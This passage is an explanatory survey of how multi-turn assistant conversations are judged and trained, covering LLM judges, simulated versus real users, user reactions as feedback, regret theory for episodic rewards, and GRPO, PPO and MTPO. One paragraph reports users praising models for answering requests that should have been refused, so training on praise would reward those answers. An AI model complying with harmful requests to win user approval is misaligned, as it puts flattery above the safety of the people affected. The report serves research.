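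Züfle and colleagues then tried the judges on 200 calls in which a person booked or changed a flight with a human agent or one of four AI systems. This time, outside raters compared how well the agents had completed the task, so the labels don't show what the callers thought. Human raters agreed with each other on 84% of the pairs. Always choosing the shorter call picked the better-rated one in 65% of pairs, and none of the judges beat that. For strangers' conversations, choosing the longer one had worked. People keep talking when they enjoy a chat but want to be done when they are booking a flight, so a judge that favours length will do well on the first kind of conversation and badly on the second.

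Showing a judge both conversations at once didn't help much, and two of the models picked whichever came first about 90% of the time. The researchers' main proposal is to put different judges on a common scale. Each judge's score $c$ becomes

$$t(c) = \theta_0 + \theta_1 c, \quad \theta_1 > 0,$$

with the two constants chosen so that the judge's scores on a small reference set are spread out like people's. Scores from different judges then become comparable. But because the line always slopes upwards, it leaves every judge's ranking of the conversations exactly as it was, so a judge that ranks them badly will still do so after calibration.

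These judges had at most about 30 billion parameters, and stronger models might do better. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* gives some indication of how much better, although it covers single turns rather than whole conversations. Its generic judges, all based on a small model, had correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 with users' ratings of 6,474 replies. Giving the judge a summary of the user's earlier ratings and requirements raised the correlation to 0.36. With such a summary, a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 users, which still accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in their ratings. No judge could reach 1, because users' ratings are noisy, but it isn't clear what the highest achievable correlation is.

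The same benchmark also suggests that part of what a judge lacks is information about the user rather than the conversation. Reusing the user's own rating of a similar earlier turn gave a correlation of 0.33, almost as high as that of the judge with the summary. But this method was much worse at identifying replies that dissatisfied the user, so reading the reply does help.

### Simulated users

Most experiments that train an assistant on whole conversations use simulated users, because training can require many thousands of conversations and collecting them from people is slow and expensive. The simulator sometimes scores the conversation too, but more often it only writes the user's messages, and a test or an LLM judge scores the result. Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM this way.

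Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared simulated users with real ones in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*. They asked 146 people to plan trips, recipes, gifts or ways of learning a skill with an AI assistant, and had language models with personal profiles do the same kinds of tasks. This produced 2,124 conversations with people and 1,856 with simulated users. Both groups then rated the assistant's answers from 0 to 2 for detail, practical usefulness and variety.

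| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rating for detail | 68% | 99.7% |
| Highest rating for practical usefulness | 59% | 99.7% |
| Highest rating for variety | 69% | 91% |
| Conversations with only positive feedback to the assistant | 25% | 99.6% |
| Conversations in which the user promised to follow the advice | 14% | 96% |
| Average length of a user's message, in tokens (word pieces) | 37 | 178 |

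Such ratings are nearly useless for training. For two conversations picked at random, people's ratings for detail would differ about 45% of the time, but the simulated users' ratings would differ only about 0.6% of the time. A method that learns by comparing a better conversation with a worse one would therefore have almost no pairs to learn from.

The simulated users might have been happier partly because their conversations were better. They talked only to GPT models, while people were assigned assistants from several companies. But differences between the assistants are unlikely to explain the whole gap. People gave the top rating for practical usefulness to 59% of their own conversations, and simulated users gave it to 99.7% of theirs. Outside annotators gave it to 83% of the simulated users' conversations.

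Using a separate judge for the rating solves only part of the problem, because simulated users also behave differently from people. Their messages were almost five times as long, and they more often asked for a complete plan at the start, while people tended to work step by step. Training with users who explain everything in the first message gives an assistant little incentive to learn when to ask a question, which is one of the main things whole-conversation training is supposed to teach.

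Deng and colleagues found that the choice of simulated user can affect a model's score. For the same tasks, average scores differed by 7.0 points between the best and worst types of user in health consultations, 8.1 in programming and 9.0 in customer service, but only 1.6 in mathematics. The gap could be larger for individual models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76 on 100 programming tasks when the user was the detail-minded professional, and 93 when the user was a learner who wanted examples first.

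The health consultations suggest one way these gaps arise. With a well-informed, forthcoming patient, assistants covered more of the questions a doctor should ask (by 7 points) and learned more of the facts of the case (by 16 points) than with a private, hurried novice. In one example, the informed patient volunteered blood tests and scans that the novice never mentioned. A simulator that always plays the forthcoming patient will make an assistant look better at taking a medical history than it is. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that simulators tend to behave this way unless instructed otherwise.

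In five of the six areas, Deng and colleagues also audited whether the simulated users stuck to their cards and to the facts of the task, and about 96% of the conversations passed. So the simulators followed instructions, but the study had no human participants to check whether a real hurried novice would act as the card describes. The gaps it reports therefore measure how much results change from one simulated user to another, and the difference between simulated and real users could be larger or smaller.

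### Reactions in the conversation

Users also judge the assistant while they are talking to it. In her fourth message, the nurse judged the third reply without being asked, by pointing out the missing paragraph. Liu and colleagues studied such reactions in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS comes from a website where people compare language models. The researchers counted praise as positive feedback. They counted feedback as negative when the user rephrased the request, said that the reply was wrong, said how to correct it, or asked for something it had left out.

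By this definition, reactions are very common. When the researchers labelled 108 conversations by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported far fewer reactions in WildChat. Shi, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and it found at least one in 12.8% of the 148,715 conversations with more than one turn.

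Part of the gap must come from the definitions, because a follow-up request can be a complaint or just the next step. The nurse's request for a one-page version could be either. Automatic labelling probably also misses a lot of feedback. In Liu and colleagues' test on complete conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were false alarms.

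Both groups then used the reactions for training, with different results. Shi and colleagues built pairs of a worse and a better reply. The worse reply was one that had drawn a complaint, and GPT-4 wrote the better one after reading a summary of what the user seemed to want. This produced 20,281 examples, including one set of GPT-4 pairs. Training on the GPT-4 pairs raised the small model Phi 3's score from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers.

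Most of this gain probably came from GPT-4's writing. Phi 3 reached 32.5% when Shi and colleagues trained it on pairs of GPT-4 answers to ordinary prompts, without user reactions. Qwen 2, another small model, did slightly better on two of the four measures when trained on these pairs than when trained on GPT-4 pairs based on reactions. Reactions helped more consistently when the small models wrote both answers in each pair.

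Liu and colleagues separated the two influences more directly. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once without it, and trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the results. With WildChat data, including the complaint raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and more complicated requests, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. Rewriting randomly chosen replies worked at least as well on WildBench as rewriting the ones that users had complained about.

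The researchers suggest that users in WildBench already state clearly what they want. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow their instructions less closely. Both groups used language models to score the benchmarks, so neither result shows whether real users would have been more satisfied.

Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections, and in LMSYS they were also of lower quality. When Liu and colleagues read them, they found users congratulating the model for answering requests it should have refused. A developer who rewards every praised reply would reward some of these answers too. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the model to keep its new replies safe, but warn that this won't always work.

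Reactions are also a biased sample of what users think. Shi and colleagues found 27,711 messages with signs of dissatisfaction and 8,186 with signs of satisfaction, and acknowledge that their data overrepresents unhappy users. Someone who is pleased with a reply usually carries on without saying so. The nurse never thanked the assistant for its opening question, although it probably improved the letter more than any other reply, so a developer who relied on her reactions would learn about the mistake but not that the question had helped. Reactions still have one advantage over the final score because they point to a particular reply.

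### Turns or whole conversations

This leads to a dispute over whether people should judge single turns or whole conversations. Smith and colleagues argue that the quality of a conversation depends on more than the quality of each reply. If a bot tells the same story twice, each reply may be good on its own, and only someone who reads both will notice the repetition. A related argument is that nobody can judge a reply before seeing what follows it, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the clarifying question.

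*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, however, raises the concern that a whole-conversation score dilutes the few turns that matter most. If the score is an average of turn ratings, improving one reply from terrible to excellent on a five-point scale raises it by 0.8 in a 5-turn conversation, but by only 0.33 in a 12-turn one.

The argument about what follows a reply is a reason to wait until the end before judging, but not really a reason to prefer whole-conversation scores. People can wait and still judge each reply separately, as Chu and colleagues' users did. Repetition and contradiction are harder to capture with turn ratings, because the fault lies in the relation between two replies and a rater has to decide which one to mark down.

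Smith and colleagues tested how well each kind of judgement distinguishes a better bot from a worse one. They compared their largest bot with a version that gave shorter replies, a much smaller bot, and one that had not been trained on conversations. Workers either chose between two replies at every turn, compared two whole conversations, or rated a single bot after each reply and at the end of the conversation. The table shows how often the largest bot won when the question was which bot people would prefer to talk to.

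| Largest bot compared with | Choice at every turn | Comparison of whole conversations | Rating of each reply | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Much smaller bot | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Bot without conversation training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best for every comparison. Choosing at every turn worked very well for comparisons with the untrained bot, because its replies often made no sense in context and people notice that immediately during a conversation. Whole-conversation judgements had a small advantage when the differences were subtler. A fifth method, in which people compared conversations that each bot had held with itself, gave results fairly close to those from comparing whole conversations.

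The figures for single turns make that method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers left out the opening turns and counted which bot won more of the rest, after finding that this separated the bots better. They also assumed that the largest bot was the best. The experiment therefore shows which method most easily detects an expected difference, not necessarily which one best captures what a user thought.

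*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that seems to favour collecting judgements of single turns rather than whole conversations. The study collected 32,459 human preference labels for conversations that mix text and images, some for single turns and some for whole conversations. Models that learned from the turn labels predicted people's preferences better than models that learned directly from the whole-conversation labels. AI judges also agreed with people on about 60% of the turn labels and a noticeably smaller share of the whole-conversation labels.

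The advantage is less clear in Chen and colleagues' further tests. When six AI models gave scores, their average correlation with people's scores was 0.18 to 0.24 for qualities of single turns and 0.09 to 0.19 for qualities of the whole conversation. When the models instead chose the better of two options, they matched people 50 to 54% of the time for turns and 51 to 55% for whole conversations, hardly better than guessing. Judgements of whole conversations helped predict judgements of turns more than the reverse, perhaps because people's general preferences are more stable than their reactions to a particular reply.

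InterMT can't show what users care about, because language models wrote both sides of its conversations and paid annotators judged them afterwards. Its results mainly show that turn labels are easier to predict, which matters if the aim is to build a reward model cheaply. Relying on these labels alone is risky, though, because InterMT also reports conversations in which each reply looked good but the assistant drifted away from what the user had asked for and left out key steps.

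The final judgement seems to be the better target if the aim is to satisfy the user, because it can reflect a repair, a repetition or a letter that never gets finished. Turn labels seem better for finding out what went wrong. Smith and colleagues suggest that a better method would look at single turns and still produce an overall judgement, but when they mixed the two kinds of comparison, the result was only a compromise between them. A developer could instead ask for the overall score first, and then ask which reply did most to raise or lower it. The second question then can't influence the overall score, and the nurse would have to think about only one or two replies rather than rate all five.

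## What can be inferred from one score per conversation

If the nurse gives only a 7, the developer has a transcript and a number. The developer may be able to infer what a user values in individual replies from many such pairs, but this depends on the kinds of conversation as well as their number.

Take the simplest case, in which a score is the sum of what each reply is worth to the user. One conversation contains a clarifying question and a long answer, and scores 7. Another contains a question and a short answer, and scores 5. If $v_Q$, $v_L$ and $v_S$ are the values of the question, the long answer and the short answer, then

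$$v_Q + v_L = 7, \qquad v_Q + v_S = 5.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $v_L - v_S = 2$, so the long answer is worth two points more to this user. The value of the question is still unknown. It could be 3, with answers worth 4 and 2, or −1, with answers worth 8 and 6. A thousand more conversations of these two kinds wouldn't help, because each contains exactly one question. A conversation with only a long answer would determine the question's value. For example, if it scored 4, the question would be worth 3.

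A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that what people value is often only partly identifiable, because several sets of values fit even unlimited data equally well. For sums, there is a simple test. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of replies of kind $j$ in conversation $i$, so that

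$$R_i = \sum_j n_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The scores determine every value only if every possible change to the values would change at least one score. The first two conversations don't meet this condition, because adding a point to the question's value and subtracting one from each answer's value leaves both scores unchanged.

Such a gap matters only if a decision depends on it. An assistant that will always ask needs to know only that long answers are better. Similarly, a developer who knows the differences between the three scores, but not the scores themselves, can still work out that the question is worth 3 and the extra length 2. The developer can't work out the answers' absolute values, but doesn't need them if every conversation contains exactly one answer. For the same reason, a generous user who adds a point to every score does no harm here.

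Some facts about a reply may not affect the scores. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that, with outcome scores alone, any test of whether a step was correct must rely on a difference in outcomes. If a user completely forgives every mistake that the assistant repairs, we can't tell from the scores that those replies were mistakes.

### When the score is a sum

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, turn this kind of reasoning into a learning method. Their learner sees which situations occurred and what it did in each, but gets only the sum of the hidden rewards, with some noise. It estimates the values by regularized least squares:

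$$\hat v = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(R_i - \sum_j n_{ij} v_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j v_j^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations. The last term favours small values, and it produces a single answer even when the data don't. With a very small $\lambda$, the first two conversations above give 4 for the question, 3 for the long answer and 1 for the short one. These numbers fit both scores perfectly, but only the preference for small values singled them out.

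Relying on these estimates could be a lasting mistake. Suppose the question is really worth −1 and the answers 8 and 6. An assistant that trusts the estimates expects a score of 7 if it asks and 3 if it doesn't, so it always asks. It gets the 7 it expected and never discovers that it could have scored 8 by not asking. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar problem in a more general setting. A learner that first fits a reward model and then plans with it can get stuck gathering no useful data, however long it continues.

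Efroni and colleagues avoid this problem by making the learner explore. One of their algorithms adds a bonus to policies whose total value is uncertain. Another, based on Thompson sampling, adds random noise to the estimates, with more noise where there is less evidence. The assistant would then sometimes skip the question and learn whether skipping it is better.

Exploration has a cost, which theorists measure as *regret*, the score lost while learning:

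$$\text{Regret}(N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(V^* - V^{\pi_i}\big).$$

Here $V^*$ is the expected score of the best policy, and $V^{\pi_i}$ is the expected score of the policy used in conversation $i$. The trapped assistant loses a point in every conversation, so its regret after 100 conversations is 100. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than $N$, so its average loss per conversation shrinks towards zero.

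Let $M$ be the number of combinations of situation and reply, and $K$ the number of turns. If the learner already knows how users respond to each reply, Efroni and colleagues prove that the bonus algorithm's regret grows at most as $MK\sqrt N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. That algorithm is computationally infeasible in general. Thompson sampling is practical, but its bound is larger, at $M^{3/2}K\sqrt N$. Having to learn how users respond multiplies that bound by $\sqrt{SK}$, where $S$ is the number of situations. Under each bound, halving the average loss takes about four times as many conversations.

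These bounds are useful only if $M$ is fairly small. An assistant's situation is the whole history, and there are too many possible histories to count, so the developer has to describe replies by a limited number of features, as the example did with "question" and "long answer". The learner also needs the transcripts. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) shows that if the learner sees only the total score and not the steps, regret must grow exponentially with the length of the episode in the worst case. A developer who kept the ratings but deleted the conversations would be in roughly this position.

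### Learning from old conversations

A developer often starts with conversations that an earlier version of the assistant has already had, and can't choose new ones. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that total scores are then almost as good as a score for every step, if the old data cover what the new policy does. They fit step values to the totals by least squares. When totals lie between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a new policy $\pi$ is at most of order

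$$K^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The coverage number $C$ is the largest ratio, over all situations and replies, of how often the new policy reaches the situation and gives that reply to how often the old policy does. If the old assistant always asked a question and the new one never does, $C$ is infinite, which is the same problem as the unidentified question.

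Suppose instead that the old assistant chose at random between asking and answering in each of ten turns, and the new one always answers. If only the turn number matters, $C$ is 2. Many researchers had expected learning from totals to require far more data than this suggests, because the old assistant would produce ten answers in a row only once in 1,024 conversations. Jia and colleagues show that a $C$ of 2 is enough to avoid that requirement.

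For assistants, however, the theorem helps only if a short summary of the history is enough to predict both the user's next message and the value of the next reply. If the situation in turn 10 has to include the whole conversation so far, a conversation that has reached it with nine answers is already rare in the old data, and $C$ rises to 1,024 after all.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a learner that chooses its own conversations. Given a suitable form of coverage, the learner needs only about $K$ times as many episodes as it would with a reward for every step. The same holds if it receives comparisons between whole episodes. But they also construct a two-step problem with $d$ features in which the number of episodes must grow exponentially with $d$, whereas it would grow only as $d^2$ with a separate reward for each step. One score may therefore not be enough even for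 a short conversation. The rewards in this problem are non-linear functions of the features, which can make their total much harder to learn from than either reward alone.

### One label for the whole conversation

Sometimes the only feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study a learner that gets one such label per episode, and they don't assume that single steps have values. Instead, a list of known features $\phi(\tau)$ describes the whole conversation, and the user's unknown weights $w$ determine the probability of a good label:

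$$P(\text{good} \mid \tau) = \sigma\big(w \cdot \phi(\tau)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A feature can be anything the developer can compute from the transcript, such as whether the assistant repaired its last mistake.

Regret, now counted in lost good labels, again grows as $\sqrt N$, but choosing the policy may take too much computation. To get a practical algorithm, Chatterji and colleagues assume that the features add up over the steps and that the learner can explore each of them. The algorithm's regret grows as $N^{2/3}$, so reducing the average loss tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many conversations, compared with 100 times at the $\sqrt N$ rate.

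The bounds also contain a constant that can grow exponentially with the size of the weights, because labels carry little information when nearly all of them are the same. An assistant that almost always gets a thumbs-up is therefore hard to improve using only these ratings. If $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$ is 0, half the labels are good. If it is 5, more than 99% are good, and estimating it equally well takes about 38 times as many labels.

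Maximizing good labels also differs from maximizing total value. Suppose a safe last reply leaves $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$ unchanged, and a risky one raises or lowers it by 2 with equal probability, so the average total is the same for both. If the total is 2 before the last reply, the safe reply earns a good label 88% of the time and the risky one 74%. If the total is −2, the safe reply earns a good label 12% of the time and the risky one 26%, so an assistant maximizing good labels should take the risk when the conversation has gone badly. Chatterji and colleagues note that the best policy may therefore depend on the whole history. This is less of a problem for a language model, which reads the history anyway.

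Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extend the approach to grades from 0 to $G-1$. Each grade $i$ has its own unknown weights $w_i$, and

$$P(\text{grade } i \mid \tau) = \frac{e^{w_i\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{G-1} e^{w_j\cdot\phi(\tau)}}.$$

The learner already knows how the environment responds to its actions, and tries to maximize the expected grade. The stated regret again grows as $\sqrt N$, with a factor exponential in the size of the weights.

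The theorem has its own identifiability problem. It assumes that a matrix built from the data is invertible, meaning that the data determine all the weights. But adding the same numbers to every grade's weights changes none of the probabilities, so the matrix as defined is never invertible. Fixing one grade's weights at zero would remove this ambiguity, but a single conversation still couldn't separate the effects of several features, so the learner would need some varied conversations before the bound could apply.

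The method worked in a simulation. An agent moved around an 8-by-8 grid, collecting three coins and trying to reach a goal, and received one of four or six grades at the end of each episode. It learned a good policy over runs of 6,000 episodes, though more slowly when Elahi and colleagues replaced some of the grades with random ones. The grade depended largely on whether the agent had picked up each coin and whether it had reached the goal, and its seven features included all of these, whereas nobody has a comparable list of features for cover letters.

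Grades should in principle carry more information than a thumbs up or down, since a developer can reduce them to good and bad. The theorem doesn't show how much the extra information helps, because its bound grows with the number of grades.

### Asking more often

A developer could also ask for a rating partway through a conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode into $m$ equal segments and give the learner one rating per segment. Whether a larger $m$ helps depends on the kind of rating.

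If each rating is the sum of the rewards in its segment, asking more often makes little difference, because more ratings come in but each covers less of the conversation. Du and colleagues' regret bound grows as $M\sqrt{KN}$, and $m$ appears only in a logarithm. Suppose every turn adds an independent error with variance 1. One score for ten turns has an error variance of 10. Scores for the two halves have a variance of 5 each, so their sum also has a variance of 10. A separate rating for the clarifying question would reveal its value immediately, but a learner that can leave the question out will also discover its value from total scores.

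The result depends on that assumption about errors. If every rating were equally noisy no matter how much it covered, for example because people round to whole numbers, the sum of ten ratings would include ten errors, so a single score would measure the total better.

With good-or-bad labels, asking more often can help enormously. Du and colleagues' bound contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{K r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

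where $r_{\max}$ is the largest value a single reply can have. A long segment can build up such a high total that its label is almost certain to be good, whether or not the assistant could have done better. Shorter segments have smaller totals, and their labels vary more. Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size in the worst case.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) find the same contrast when $d$ known features describe the replies. For sums, their upper and lower bounds both grow as $d\sqrt{KN}$. Du and colleagues' bounds had left a gap of $\sqrt M$, which was too large to rule out some benefit from extra ratings. For labels, the lower bound is proportional to the exponential factor times $\sqrt m$. The table applies this to a ten-turn conversation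 in which each reply is worth at most 1.

| Labels per conversation | Exponential factor | Factor multiplied by $\sqrt m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 148 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from the second label, and going from five labels to ten adds little. One extra thumbs-up or thumbs-down in the middle of a conversation could therefore greatly reduce worst-case regret.

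The timing of that label matters too. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, each segment adds a term to the bound that grows exponentially with the segment's length, so equal segments give the smallest bound. Splitting ten turns into nine and one instead of five and five makes the main part of the bound about five times larger. The researchers leave open whether a better method could benefit from unequal segments, such as ones that end where a subtask does.

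Du and colleagues' simulations agree with the theory. With good-or-bad labels, regret rose sharply across 30,000 episodes of 100 steps when the number of segments fell from 20 to 1. When the feedback was a sum instead, in a smaller problem with 1,000 episodes, regret hardly changed.

A 10-point score is probably something between a sum and a label. It is more like a sum for a user who uses the whole scale, and more like a label for one who nearly always gives a 9 or a 10. None of this theory accounts for how being asked for a score affects the user. Efroni and colleagues warn that people who have to give more feedback may lose patience and become more negative.

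### Real judgements and real users

If a user judges a conversation by its worst turn, you can't get the score by adding up a fixed value for each turn. Suppose a conversation has two turns, each good or bad, and the user gives it a 5 if both are good and a 1 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, a least-squares fit gives each good turn a value of 2 points. But improving one of two bad turns gains nothing, and improving the only bad turn gains 4 points. The estimate also depends on how often the other turn is good in the data. A good first turn seems worthless if the second is always bad, and worth 4 points if the second is always good. Values learned from one version of the assistant may therefore be wrong for the next.

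People's judgements seem closer to an average than to this extreme. Least squares can fit an average if the developer replaces the counts $n_{ij}$ with shares of the conversation. It can also allow later turns to count more if each kind of reply has a separate value in each position, but this multiplies the number of unknown values by the number of turns.

Any score can be written as a sum of the values of the replies if a reply's value may depend on everything before it, because the developer can assign the whole score to the last reply and 0 to the others. The theorems for sums still apply in this case, but $M$ counts every possible history, and one conversation gives no information about another. Assuming that scores are sums is useful only if it lets the developer compare similar replies in different conversations.

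| Result | If the score depends on the whole conversation |
|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues: values from least squares | Fails, unless every history counts as a separate situation |
| Jia and colleagues: totals nearly as good as step scores | Holds only if the old data cover whole conversations |
| Chatterji and colleagues: $\sqrt N$ regret from labels | Survives if known features capture the judgement |
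| Chatterji and colleagues: practical algorithm with $N^{2/3}$ regret | Fails unless those features add up over the turns |
| Elahi and colleagues: $\sqrt N$ regret from grades | Survives with known features, once the weights are identifiable |
| Du and colleagues, Liu and colleagues: effect of more ratings | Not established, because both kinds of rating depend on a sum |

$Q(h_k, y_k)$, the expected outcome score after a given reply, requires none of these assumptions because it is well defined however the user arrives at the score. A developer can estimate it by continuing many conversations from the same history and reply, then averaging their scores. Comparing the averages for different replies shows which one leads to better conversations from that point, but not what a reply is worth elsewhere. Efroni and colleagues also mention a way to improve a policy directly from total scores,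 without estimating step values. The same formula works for scores that aren't sums. They warn that the method may need exponentially many episodes when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

Even when the assumptions hold, learning from one score per conversation takes many conversations. Suppose a user's scores for otherwise similar conversations have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a clarifying question raises the score by half a point on average. If the assistant asks one in half of the conversations, the standard error of the estimated effect is $3/\sqrt N$. Reducing it to a quarter of a point, so that the effect is twice its standard error, takes 144 conversations. At one rated conversation a week, that is almost three years, with 36 points of regret from the 72 conversations in which the assistant didn't ask. This would estimate the value of only one feature, and that value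 may have changed in the meantime.

The simulations used between 1,000 and 30,000 episodes for problems far simpler than writing a letter. Pooling ratings from many users can provide that many, but the estimates then describe an average user unless the method also learns how users differ.

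## Training on the conversation as a whole

A developer can train an assistant on the final judgement without scoring each reply, by looking for replies that tend to lead to better conversations. Wang and colleagues point out that scoring single steps has worked mainly where someone can verify them, as in mathematical reasoning or tool calls. Nobody can verify in the same way that the nurse's assistant was right to ask what her letter should lead with.

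### The same score for every reply

The simplest method gives every reply the outcome score of the conversation it belongs to. Developers often do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The assistant has several conversations that start from the same first message, and each conversation $i$ gets an *advantage*, which compares its score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R(\tau_i) - \bar R}{s}$$

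Here $\bar R$ is the group's mean score and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes every reply in the conversation more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose four conversations that open with the nurse's first message score 7, 6, 5 and 4. The mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.1, so each of the five replies in the conversation that scored 7 gets an advantage of 1.3. Training then makes the assistant more likely to ask its useful question, but also more likely to misread the request about night shifts and delete the whole paragraph. If the assistant handled the same request perfectly in the conversation that scored 4 and went wrong only in turn 5, training makes the correct deletion less likely.

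A reply with a higher $Q(h_k, y_k)$ leads to higher scores on average, so these errors cancel out, but only over many conversations. If the assistant makes the mistake half the time, the mistake lowers the score by one point on average, and scores otherwise vary normally with a standard deviation of 1.5, then 37% of the conversations with the mistake still score above the overall mean. Training reinforces the mistake in all of them.

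Comparing the final score with the score expected at that point in the conversation removes some of this noise. By turn 3, a good question and a fair draft may already have raised the nurse's expected score to 8. A final score of 7 then counts against the deletion, because it is compared with 8 rather than 5.5. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an older method, can make this comparison because it trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the score from the conversation so far. *Turn-PPO* (2025) applies PPO to whole replies instead of single word pieces, and cites two other projects in which PPO at this level usually did better than GRPO, especially on long and complex tasks. The critic helps only if it predicts well, and it has to learn from the same final scores.

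Equal credit has nevertheless performed well against simple alternatives. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on tasks such as travel planning, persuasion and guessing games, with a language model playing the user. The tasks measured progress after each turn, so the researchers could compare equal credit with two rules that gave some turns more credit than others. Equal credit had the best average score for both models. For the larger one, it scored 0.565, compared with 0.534 and 0.554 for the other rules.

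These differences are small, and another training run might reverse them. The way of scoring the whole conversation mattered more. The larger model scored 0.565 when early progress counted for more than late progress, and 0.508 when the researchers just added up the progress. Training collapsed when they rewarded only the turns that made measurable progress. In one guessing game, a question that narrows the possibilities earns nothing by itself, but equal credit gives it a share of the result.

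Researchers still use this kind of reward. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a model learns social skills by playing every speaker in a conversation, and the only reward comes from the final outcome.

### A preference between two conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) replaces scores with comparisons. Its method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), runs two conversations from the same starting point to the end and learns from a judgement of which is better. It also drops the usual assumption that people's choices reflect a hidden score for each conversation. No such scores exist if, for example, a user tends to prefer a quick conversation to a thorough one, a thorough one to a friendly one, and a friendly one to a quick one.

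Without scores, the quality of a policy has to be defined relative to other policies. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a conversation from policy $\pi$ is preferred to one from $\pi'$. The aim is

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Both policies also pay a penalty, with weight $\alpha$, for moving away from a fixed reference model $\mu$.

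To improve single replies, Shani and colleagues define a value function on preferences. Leaving out the penalty, it is

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(h_k, y_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\tau \succ \tau') \mid h_k, y_k\big].$$

The policy $\pi$ continues conversation $\tau$ after reply $y_k$, while its rival $\pi'$ produces $\tau'$ from the beginning. If $h_k$ already contains a mistake, such as the assistant deleting the nurse's paragraph, even the best repair should be compared with conversations in which the mistake never happened, although this may seem unfair to $\pi$.

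The rival is the current policy itself, an arrangement called self-play. Each iteration $t$ then updates the policy by mirror descent, a way of improving probabilities in limited steps:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid h) \propto \mu(y \mid h)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_t(y \mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta\,Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(h,\,y)}$$

The last factor gives more weight to replies that lead to winning conversations, and the other two keep the new policy close to the current policy and the reference policy. The learning rate $\eta$ controls the step size.

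Suppose the nurse's assistant starts out equally likely to open with a question or a guess, and conversations that open with the question win 70% of comparisons with those that open with the guess. The question then wins 60% of comparisons against the current mixture of the two, and the guess wins 40%. With $\eta = 1$, one update raises the probability of asking from 50% to 55%. Later updates raise it further, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ the pull toward the reference model keeps it from rising above 88%.

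Shani and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium, which is unique once the penalty is included. With a learning rate that shrinks over time, the distance between them after $t$ iterations is at most

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) \le \frac{32\,K B^2}{\alpha^2 (t+1)},$$

where $B$ limits the size of the $Q$ values. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the conversations of two policies differ, and is zero if they are the same. The guarantee applies to the latest policy, so the developer doesn't need to average over earlier ones.

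The bound is very loose. For five turns, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, it is $16{,}000/(t+1)$. The proof also assumes exact values for every possible history. In the version for language models, a critic estimates the values, a preference model trained in advance chooses the winner, and the researchers leave out one of the terms that keep the steps small. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect the method to behave well, but doesn't guarantee that it will for a real assistant.

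### Education Dialogue

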